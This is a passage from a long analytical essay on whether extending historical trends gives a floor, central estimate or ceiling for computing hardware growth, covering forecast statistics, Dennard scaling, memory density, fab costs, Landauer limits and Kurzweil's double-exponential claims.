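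Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws again on 51 technologies using the random-walk method. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has, but were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. In most cases the two forecasts missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

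The reason is that production itself tends to grow exponentially. Cumulative production is smoother still, because adding up many years averages out the good and bad ones. When it grows at a steady logarithmic rate r and Wright's law gives an exponent ω, the cost has drift

μ = ωr,

and the two laws give the same forecast. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimated r at 0.582 and ω at −0.849, whose product is −0.494. The drift they measured directly was −0.498.

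Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production leaves its trend. If the growth rate r for transistors halved, their cost would halve every 2.8 years instead of every 1.4 under Wright's law, but Moore's law would forecast no change. Under Wright's law, an investment boom would push progress above the old trend. This assumes that production drives cost down. Lafond and colleagues stress that the data establish a correlation, and cheaper chips also lead people to buy more of them. The statistical case for a central estimate is therefore strongest when the industry's output keeps growing about as fast as it did in the years used to fit the trend.

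### How far the floor lies below the line

The variance formula turns a fitted trend into percentiles. If twenty years of data give a doubling time of two years, or about 41% growth a year, the median forecast for ten years ahead is a gain of 2⁵, or 32-fold. In Farmer and Lafond's dataset, the volatility K for transistors is 0.24. At that volatility, yearly growth around the 41% trend falls between about 11% and 80% in two years out of three.

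With m = 20 and τ = 10, the bracket in the formula comes to 10 + 100/20 = 15. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.24 × √15, or about 0.93 on the scale of natural logarithms. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the floor is

32 × exp(−1.28 × 0.93) ≈ 10.

A 10-fold gain in ten years is a doubling about every three years. The table also shows the wider spread when shocks are correlated over time, with θ = 0.63, and repeats both calculations with K = 0.38, the value for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The median gain is 32-fold in every case.

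| Volatility taken from | Shocks | Floor (10th percentile) | Ceiling (90th percentile) | Doubling time at the floor | Doubling time at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | independent | 10-fold | 105-fold | 3.0 years | 18 months |
| Transistors | in runs | 6.5-fold | 160-fold | 3.7 years | 16 months |
| DRAM | independent | 4.9-fold | 210-fold | 4.4 years | 16 months |
| DRAM | in runs | 2.6-fold | 400-fold | 7.4 years | 14 months |

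The 10th percentile is higher for a less volatile technology. With K = 0.15, the figure for solar panels, and independent shocks, it would be about 15-fold, a doubling every two and a half years. But across the 53 technologies, K tends to rise with the rate of improvement, so a forecaster can't assume that computing is steady merely because its long-run graph looks straight.

On this evidence, a floor is a slower trend than the fitted one. A forecaster who accepts the spread for transistors when shocks come in runs, but still calls 32-fold growth the floor, is in effect forecasting a median of about 160-fold, which requires doubling every 16 months for the whole decade. To justify that floor, the forecaster needs evidence that growth will be that much faster than the fitted trend.

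As the forecast gets longer, the gap between the growth rates of the central estimate and the floor narrows because good and bad years partly cancel, but the gap between their growth factors keeps widening. The rates never quite meet, because a longer forecast doesn't correct an error in the estimated drift. With transistor volatility, independent shocks and twenty years of data, the floor implies a doubling time of more than about two and a half years at any forecast length.

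### Why the average lies above the middle

The same spread pulls the mean above the median, because errors that are symmetric in the logarithm are lopsided in growth factors. If the median forecast is 32-fold growth, an outcome one standard deviation below it is about 13-fold, and an outcome one standard deviation above it is about 81-fold. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s on the log scale, the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median. With transistor volatility and independent shocks, the mean after ten years is about 49-fold. If the shocks come in runs, the mean is about 70-fold after ten years and about 8,500-fold after twenty, when the median is 1,000-fold.

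The gap between the mean and median forecasts keeps widening because an error in the drift compounds every year. Farmer and Lafond therefore forecast the median, which doesn't require estimating the volatility, K, while the mean depends heavily on it. When K is itself an estimate, the forecast follows a fat-tailed Student distribution, and the mean growth factor is infinite.

The economist John Quiggin met the same problem when he reviewed the prospects for a singularity in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005). He considered what would happen if digital technology kept taking over more of the economy, so that more and more sectors improved as fast as computers. He did not know how likely this was but noted, crediting the point to "Daniel", that "even a small probability would make a big difference to a mean projection" of growth.

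The same holds for computing power. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a feedback so strong that computing grows a million-fold in ten years, and otherwise uses the transistor spread with independent shocks. The mean rises from 49-fold to about 50,000-fold, but the median rises only from 32-fold to 34-fold, and the floor hardly changes. The forecaster can therefore take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, plan for it because the stakes are high, and still regard the extended trend as the middle of the range.

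Treating the trend line as a lower bound takes far more confidence. Suppose that growth without new feedback is equally likely to land above or below the line, and that new feedback would always lift it above. For the line to be the 10th percentile, the feedback must have an 80% chance of arriving in time. Growth would then fall below the line in half of the remaining 20% of cases, or 10% overall.

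### What happens when the process changes

All these percentiles are based on the assumption that the future comes from the same process as the past, with the same drift and volatility. Technologies sometimes break from their trends. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks but left them in the data, so the measured errors already include the effects of ordinary breaks. A break that affects a whole group of technologies at once is harder to allow for, because pooling cannot average it out.

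*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), which applied statistical methods tested on more than 50 technologies, notes that most energy models have overestimated the cost of renewables. Statistical methods have erred in the same direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared earlier forecasts with actual 2019 costs for six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell (listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*). Forecasts based on time or production were more accurate than those of experts, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, probably because policies and market forces had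 changed the whole sector. For those years, the trend was close to a lower bound on progress. Because the errors share a cause, they are much weaker evidence than six independent failures would be, but computing technologies also share causes, so forecasts for them could err together too.

The choice of model adds an uncertainty that the variance formula leaves out. *The structure of technological learning* found that several defensible ways of modelling the equipment that makes hydrogen from water gave quite different future costs, even with the same assumed learning rate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation, observed that there is no agreed best method.

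A forecaster who expects the exponential to flatten might fit an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. But Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, showed that standard fits put the final level too low, sometimes even when the data already cover 30% of the curve. He studied the spread of technologies such as electric cars, but his result suggests that early hardware data are also a poor guide to where growth will flatten.

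Statistical tests of trend forecasts give poor warning of an acceleration, which the feedback argument predicts and a constant drift rules out. On Moravec's curve for humans and computers working together, the feedback is hard to detect until near the end, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster starts 14.4 years before the curve reaches infinity, when the doubling time is almost exactly two years. Extending that trend for a decade gives 32-fold growth, while the curve gives about 40-fold. The error is only a quarter of a standard deviation at the volatility of transistors, so the forecaster would have no reason to doubt the method. Over the next four years, the trend would give about 4-fold growth, with a 90th percentile of about 8-fold, but computing on Moravec's curve would grow 23-fold.

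## The case that the trend overstates growth: physical and economic limits

A coming slowdown can be as hard to see in the data as a coming acceleration. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, a quantity N grows at its original rate g only while it is far below a fixed limit L:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/L).

On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by 1% from its initial value when computing reaches 1% of the limit, and by half when it reaches half the limit. Suppose computing initially doubles every two years and the limit is 200 times today's level. After ten years, the logistic curve has risen about 28-fold and the plain exponential 32-fold, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in the data. After twenty years, the figures are about 170-fold and 1,000-fold.

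Forecasters who treat the extended trend as a ceiling think that hardware is on a curve with an upper limit, L. Such a limit makes forecast errors lopsided, because bad luck can always push growth below the trend line, but neither good luck nor feedback can push it above L. Their best evidence is that several of the quantities grouped under Moore's law have already flattened.

### The end of Dennard scaling

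Packing more transistors onto a chip would normally make it hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM found that engineers could avoid this by reducing the voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls this method necessary for Moore's law to have lasted so long. In each generation, engineers cut the voltage and dimensions by about 30%, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022).

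The power a transistor uses is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Capacitance falls to 0.7, V² falls to 0.49, and the clock speed can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, because smaller transistors switch sooner. Power per transistor is then

0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49.

The transistor's area also falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its original value. The same chip can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, without giving off more heat.

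Lowering the voltage was the first part of this recipe to fail. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traced the problem to the threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate depends on temperature, which does not change when the transistor shrinks. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase leakage up to tenfold. Once leakage became a large part of a chip's power, engineers had to stop lowering the threshold. They could not lower the supply voltage much further either, because a transistor running barely above its threshold is slow.

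According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), voltage fell by about 15% per generation instead of 30%. With 0.85 in the formula instead of 0.7, heat per unit of area rises by 47% each generation, and if voltage does not fall at all, the heat doubles. Designers had added to the heat by doubling clock speeds each generation, faster than Dennard's rules allowed. Processors of the early 1990s already gave off more heat per unit of area than a kitchen hot plate, and the heat kept rising for another ten years.

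In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling (Markov, 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). Manufacturers turned to chips with several cores. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed if the work can be divided between them, and they use less energy because they run at a lower voltage. Clock speeds have hardly risen since. If they had kept doubling even every three years, they would have gone from 3 GHz in 2004 to nearly 500 GHz by now, but the fastest processors run at about 6 GHz.

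Moore's law continued after clock speeds stopped rising, because transistor density kept increasing. But Yudkowsky's version of the feedback needs a single chain of reasoning to run faster, and the halt in clock speed ended the easiest way to achieve that.

### Memory that no longer shrinks

A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in static memory, or SRAM, on the chip. Each bit takes six transistors, four to hold the value and two to give access to it. The access transistors must be weak enough to read a value without flipping it, yet strong enough to overwrite it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* describes how shrinking the transistors upsets this balance, because random differences between them become large relative to their size. Logic circuits tolerate such differences better because each stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1.

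TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, used a memory cell of 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre generation. (The generation names no longer refer to the size of any part of the chip.) WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the main version of the 3-nanometre generation has a cell of the same size, although transistor density across the whole chip rose about 1.6-fold. The cell is still 0.021 square micrometres in the 2-nanometre generation. TSMC's *Memory* reports that design changes raised memory density 1.1-fold in that generation.

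WikiChip Fuse worked through a hypothetical chip of ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM memory. At 5 nanometres the chip would cover 56 square millimetres, including 12.6 of memory. At 3 nanometres it would cover 44, but the memory would still take up 12.6. Even if the logic then shrank to nothing, the chip would become only 3.5 times smaller. Logic density is also growing more slowly. TechNode's *TSMC to begin production of next-gen A14 1.4nm process in 2028* (2025) reports that the generation TSMC plans for 2028 will fit just over 20% more logic into the same area than the 2-nanometre generation. At that pace, logic density would take roughly a decade to double.

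A computer's main memory, DRAM, sits on separate chips and stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so manufacturers make it taller as they make it narrower, and etching such deep, narrow shapes is expensive. Dayo, Liu and colleagues conclude in *The Future of Memory* (2025) that newer generations of DRAM have smaller cells but not cheaper ones, and that the cost per byte has been flat for over a decade.

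Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, estimate that DRAM density grew about 100-fold per decade in its best years but only twofold in the last decade. Capacity per DRAM chip has grown slightly faster. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that quadrupling capacity from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold gains took three to six.

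Price trends are noisier. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a common type of DRAM fell to about half its price per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025, which does not fit a flat trend. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI chips use, became 35% more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025. Demand from AI roughly doubled the price of mainstream memory modules in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Kernel's Write* (2026).

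DRAM is the clearest case where extending a past trend gave an upper bound on growth. Suppose a forecaster expected another 100-fold gain in density, with the uncertainty that the random-walk model gives for DRAM when shocks are correlated over time. A twofold gain would be about two standard deviations below that forecast, and a result that low should occur about one time in forty. These odds are rough because the uncertainty estimate comes from data on cost, not density. But the capacitor provides a physical reason for the slowdown, so a change in the underlying process is a more likely explanation than a run of bad luck.

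### The price of a factory

Moore's original trend depended on cost, and the equipment for making smaller transistors keeps getting more expensive. Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If the industry's sales grow more slowly than that, fewer and fewer companies can afford the next factory, and eventually none can.

Rock's law, which says the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, is itself an exponential trend that overshot. A new Samsung plant cost about $14 billion in 2015, so the law predicts a cost of about $67 billion by 2024. That year, TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Factories differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but costs have clearly grown more slowly than the law predicts.

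A more expensive factory doesn't make transistors more expensive if it produces proportionally more of them. Cost per transistor is therefore better evidence than factory cost, and it supports the case that the trend overstates growth. One version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits about 56% more transistors on a wafer that costs about 35% more, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm fab costs*. That is about 16% more transistors per dollar, the weakest gain of any major generation in over fifty years. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen.

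The price-performance of AI chips has nonetheless kept improving, by about 49% a year in Epoch AI's sales data for 2023 to 2025. Transistors were barely getting cheaper, so most of that gain must have come from other sources, such as designs better suited to AI and lower-precision arithmetic.

Installed capacity faces a separate limit because it has grown mainly through spending. If spending on AI chips rose another 16-fold, as it did from 2023 to 2025, it would reach nearly $4 trillion a year. A second such rise would bring it to about half of current world output.

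### The Landauer limit and the remaining room

Even free factories would leave the cost of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information has a minimum price. Before the erasure, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At a temperature T of 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is

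kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule can therefore power at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to calculate a limit on arithmetic operations per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers gives one 8-bit result, so it loses 8 bits. The paper rounds this up to 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The paper gives this gap as about 6.

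Conventional chips cannot get that close. Forethought estimates that they have room for about 2 orders of magnitude of further improvement in energy efficiency. It takes this figure from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), so the two estimates are not independent. The paper adds up the energy used to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A transistor has to use perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to hold a bit reliably despite thermal noise. Wires probably use more energy than transistors now, and the charge needed per centimetre of wire did not fall between 2007 and 2022.

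Nobody knows the best achievable value for any of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a wide range and ran a simulation that drew from these ranges at random. The middle result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is 207 times what Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, achieves (about 1.4 × 10¹²). Ho and colleagues summarize the possible gain as 50- to 1,000-fold.

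Markov cites work suggesting that circuits running close to the threshold voltage could use 100 times less energy than those of 2014. But they would be slower, so the same amount of computing would take more chips.

| Estimate of remaining room | Gain | Doublings | Years at a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 50-fold | 5.6 | 11 |
| Forethought, current paradigm | 100-fold | 6.6 | 13 |
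| Ho and colleagues, middle | 207-fold | 7.7 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 1,000-fold | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought, total | 1,000,000-fold | 19.9 | 40 |

Ho and colleagues count from 2022, so the middle estimate falls in the late 2030s. Their simulation has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the spread is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the limit has about a 12% chance of lying below the 32-fold gain that the trend would give in ten years, and about an 84% chance of lying below the 1,000-fold gain it would give in twenty. Extending the trend therefore gives a plausible central estimate for the energy efficiency of conventional chips over ten years, but something close to a ceiling over twenty.

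Price-performance has more room to improve, because energy is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and efficiency rose 207-fold and then stopped, the same amount of computing would cost about $14.50 instead of $33,000. That is a gain of some 2,300-fold, or 22 years of doubling every two years. With flat energy prices, conventional chips could not improve price-performance any further on the middle estimate.

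Passing the limit on conventional chips would take a different technology, such as reversible computing, which avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing bits. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that already run below the limit at 4 kelvin, but nobody has built them at a large scale. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that reversible machines would need more complicated designs and harder error correction, and would bring little benefit on Earth, where energy is cheap. Forethought's other 4 orders of magnitude are physically possible, but no existing trend leads to them.

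Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would add 5 orders of magnitude to installed capacity even if chips stopped improving.

### Thirty years of false alarms

In November 1996, Eugene Leitl replied to Yudkowsky's statement that computer power doubles every two years, "Not true. We're in the saturation zone already." Leitl pointed out that memory bandwidth, or how fast data can move in and out of memory, was hardly rising. He expected a jump when machines with many parallel processors became mainstream, then a halt at the limits of photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon.

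Engineers have moved those limits. Markov explains that light from the industry's standard laser, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, should not have been able to print features much smaller than 69 nanometres. Engineers learned to distort the printing mask so that the blurred image had the right shape, and used the same laser to make chips down to the 14-nanometre generation. When the insulating layer in a transistor was only a few atoms thick, they redesigned the transistor as an upright fin with the insulation wrapped around it. The latest candidates are designs with vertically stacked components. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) include Samsung's transistors stacked in pairs and its DRAM with 16 layers of cells.

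Constantin's article, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, raised a more recent false alarm. In one of its scenarios, slow memory limits the growth of AI computing to threefold by 2030, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The premise about memory also failed. Going by Ma and Patterson's figures for the fastest memory stacks, the bandwidth available to a leading Nvidia chip rose fourfold between 2022 and 2026, because each chip now has more stacks and each stack is faster.

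This record shows that an obstacle in one component is a poor guide to when computing as a whole will stop improving. Critics usually know the obstacle in detail but cannot know the workaround, which often hasn't been invented yet. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to critics who identify a barrier without showing that no workaround is possible.

But many of the warnings were accurate about the specific problems they described. Clock speeds stalled, DRAM density fell far behind its old trend, and memory bandwidth, which Leitl complained about, is still a bottleneck. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold on 64-bit numbers, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The trend survived partly because people changed which quantity they were tracking. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, written by a committed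 optimist, concedes that his 2021 defence of further scaling missed how serious the SRAM problem would be and put too much hope in new kinds of memory, most of which came to nothing.

Some of the replacements also run out. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times, and only two more halvings are possible before they reach a single bit. Stacking adds transistors but not much surface for heat to escape through. These gains resemble the "cleverness" that Moore removed from his forecast in 1975, when he saw that little empty space remained on the chip.

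A run of failed predictions that the trend would end does not show that no limit exists, since any trend that eventually ends would produce the same run until then. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the trend ends soon. If an event has not happened in n trials, and nothing else is known, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Treating each of the six decades since 1965 as a trial gives a one-in-eight chance that the trend ends in the next decade. That is higher than the one-in-ten chance of falling short, for any reason, that a lower bound at the 10th percentile allows.

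## Whether the doubling time has been getting shorter

Laplace's rule accounts only for whether the trend continued through each decade. If growth also sped up from one decade to the next, a forecaster has a reason to treat a constant doubling time as a lower bound on growth, even without a theory about artificial researchers. Growth would have regularly exceeded the rate being extrapolated.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

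The best-known claim that the doubling time has been getting shorter comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

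Over that period, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then chips. Kurzweil thinks that each technology follows its own S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one's curve flattens. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it, so a slowdown in flat silicon chips doesn't by itself refute his view.

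His model has three parts. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do, which is V times N, the amount they spend on it. Spending grows exponentially at some rate g:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

N = N₀ exp(gt).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

d(ln V)/dt = c₁c₂N.

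The growth rate of computing power is therefore proportional to spending. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, which makes V a double exponential. The solution printed in the essay has t² in the exponent, which is a slower curve, but the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines is a true double exponential:

log₁₀ V = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

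Differentiating this gives the doubling time at any date.

| Year | Doubling time on the fitted curve | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years | 18% |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 37% |
| 2000 | 14 months | 78% |
| 2025 | 11 months | 118% |
| 2050 | 8 months | 189% |

On such a curve, the extended trend would be close to a lower bound. A forecaster in 2000 who took the average rate of the previous twenty years, a doubling every 16 months, and extended it for a decade would predict a gain of about 160-fold, while the curve rises about 450-fold. If shocks were independent and growth were as volatile as transistor costs, the extended trend would sit at about the 14th percentile of outcomes after ten years and the 3rd after twenty.

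However, the model fits the curve badly. The fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year, and in the model spending must rise at the same pace. Actual spending on computing grew far faster in the twentieth century, since there was hardly a computer industry before 1950. Either extra money had a much weaker effect than the model assumes, or something else held growth back. Hanson raised the same objection in 1998 about the growing number of hardware researchers.

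### Tuomi's figures

In 2002 the Finnish innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that there had been no regular exponential. He compared popular versions of Moore's law with Intel's product data and with economists' price indexes. The transistor count on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

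The count then rose sharply again, because Intel had begun to put fast memory on the processor chip, and memory packs transistors more tightly than logic. One Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with on-chip memory released a few months later had 19 million. The doubling time did lengthen over Tuomi's three periods, but later chips offset that slowdown. From the first microprocessor, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4, with 42 million, the count doubled about every two years on average, which is Moore's 1975 rate.

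Prices are harder to compare, because a $1,000 computer from 1999 does much more than one from 1989. Economists use hedonic indexes, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed, and subtract the value of the improvements. Tuomi collected several such series, and the halving times in this table follow from the yearly price falls he cites.

| Quality-adjusted price | Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
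|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 1974–1979 | 41% | 16 months |
| Memory chips | 1980–1985 | 37% | 18 months |
| Memory chips | 1986–1996 | 19% | 39 months |
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |

Progress in memory slowed while progress in whole computers sped up, so the same article has evidence for both sides. Tuomi gives halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months for desktop computers, but these contain an arithmetic error. A quantity growing by 41% a year doubles in 24 months, but a price falling by 41% a year keeps 59% of its value each year and halves in 16 months. The error affects his conclusion that the price of computing never halved every 18 months, because on this index it fell slightly faster than that in the late 1990s.

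Another index he cites, by the economist Ariel Pakes, shows personal computer prices falling by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, which is a halving in 45 months. For computer processors between 1972 and 1984, one group of researchers found that prices fell 19.2% a year using the hedonic method and 8.5% using a method that follows the price of individual models. A trend in the doubling time would have to be large to be detectable given differences of that size.

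Emerson's (2003) press notice, *Technological Acceleration*, announced a debate between the two men at Stanford that September. Kurzweil's position already contained an answer to most of the criticisms. He agreed that transistor counts were the wrong thing to track and preferred speed per dollar, which also captures better processor designs. This answers the objection based on the 54-month figure. It is a weaker answer to Tuomi's finding that the instructions per second of Intel's processors took somewhat more than three years to double during their first two decades, although that figure leaves out price.

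Tuomi pointed to irregularities such as the three and a half years after 1982 when the speed ratings of Intel's processors did not rise. Kurzweil could reply that a chain of S-curves is bound to be uneven. That is fair, but it makes his theory hard to test, because the theory then allows almost any pause as long as growth later resumes.

Tuomi also objected that computing power has no stable definition. Engineers keep revising the benchmark programs, partly because manufacturers learn to tune their machines to them, and one instruction may handle far more data than another. This objection barely weakens the claim that computing has improved enormously, since no plausible error in the rating of an old calculator could cancel a many-trillionfold gain. It is a more serious problem for the claim that growth accelerated, because acceleration appears as a bend in the trend line, and a few misrated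 machines at either end can create or remove one.

Finally, Tuomi and Kurzweil disagreed about spending. Tuomi attributed the industry's fast progress to an unusual run of new markets, from calculators to the internet, that absorbed whatever the factories could make. He expected this to end once computing became a large part of national economies. In Kurzweil's equations, too, growth accelerates only because spending keeps rising. Neither account gives a reason to expect acceleration if spending levels off.

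### One break or a steady bend

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer and more careful record in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). He estimated the cost, in constant dollars and in hours of labour, of a standard amount of arithmetic for everything from clerks working by hand to modern computers. He found only a small improvement in the century before the Second World War, perhaps tenfold. Growth then jumped, averaging 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling every 19 months. In the later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he again found a major break around the war and estimated that computing had improved since the manual era by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison.

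Kurzweil's fitted curve gives an average doubling time of 20 months for 1940 to 2000, nearly the same as Nordhaus's. The two therefore agree about how much computing improved over the period, but they differ on how the growth rate changed. Nordhaus finds one large jump, at about the time electronics replaced moving parts, whereas Kurzweil's rate rises gradually throughout the century.

In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested statistically whether growth had been exponential or faster. They used six series on how well people could store, transmit and process information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. In all six they could reject a constant exponential growth rate, but not a shortening doubling time. They took this as a reason to doubt that the trends could last.

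This is the strongest statistical evidence for acceleration, but a single jump in the growth rate can also make a test reject the straight line. Suppose that computing per dollar grew by 2.3% a year from 1900 to 1940, which is tenfold a century, and by 55% a year from 1940 to 2000. The doubling time would then have been a constant 19 months for the last sixty years. But a parabola fitted to the whole century on a logarithmic scale, with the data spread evenly, would give a doubling time of about 13 months in 2000 and 10 or 11 months in 2020, because it represents the single jump as a steady acceleration that continues after 2000.

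The two accounts part ways most clearly after 2000, when the double exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

### The slowdown after 2000

Operations per joule give the cleanest comparison. Their regular doubling is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey and Naffziger (2016), in *Energy Efficiency of Computing*, found that the efficiency of computers running at full output doubled every 1.57 years until about 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, once voltage stopped falling as fast as transistors shrank. The gain per decade dropped from about 83-fold to about 14-fold.

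Operations per joule grew by about 55% a year for the half century before 2000, the same rate Nordhaus found for computing per dollar. The doubling time for operations per joule then lengthened by two-thirds, although a forecaster in 2000 had good statistical reason to expect the earlier rate to continue.

Leading AI chips have done somewhat better, with efficiency doubling about every two years. But Koomey and Naffziger tracked general-purpose computers, while AI chips do a narrower range of work, so engineers can save a great deal of energy by leaving out whatever that work does not need. The three figures therefore do not show that progress slowed and then recovered.

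### Growth rates in 2025 and 2026

For AI hardware, the measured rates now range from a doubling in under six months to a doubling in about a decade.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density of TSMC's leading process | 2-nanometre generation to the one planned for 2028 | about 1.07 | roughly a decade |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | trend published in 2024 | 1.4 | 2 years |
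| Price-performance of AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 21 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Total stock of AI computing power | since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |

The first three rows describe improvements in technology, and none is close to the 11-month doubling time that Kurzweil's curve implies for today. Price-performance is the closest match to the quantity he plotted, and even the fast end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for it, 66% a year, means a doubling every 16 months. Nordhaus's postwar average of 55% lies inside the same interval, so the sales data are consistent with no lasting change in the rate since 1940, although they cover only AI chips and only three years.

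The lower rows look like the acceleration that Kurzweil described, but they include the effect of spending, and growth in quarterly sales has lately been slowing. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, doubling in under five months, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI says that hints of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

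### Better chips and more money

Quarterly sales of AI computing power rose 40-fold from 2023 to 2025. Higher spending accounts for three-quarters of this growth and better performance per dollar for the rest, measured on a logarithmic scale because growth factors multiply.

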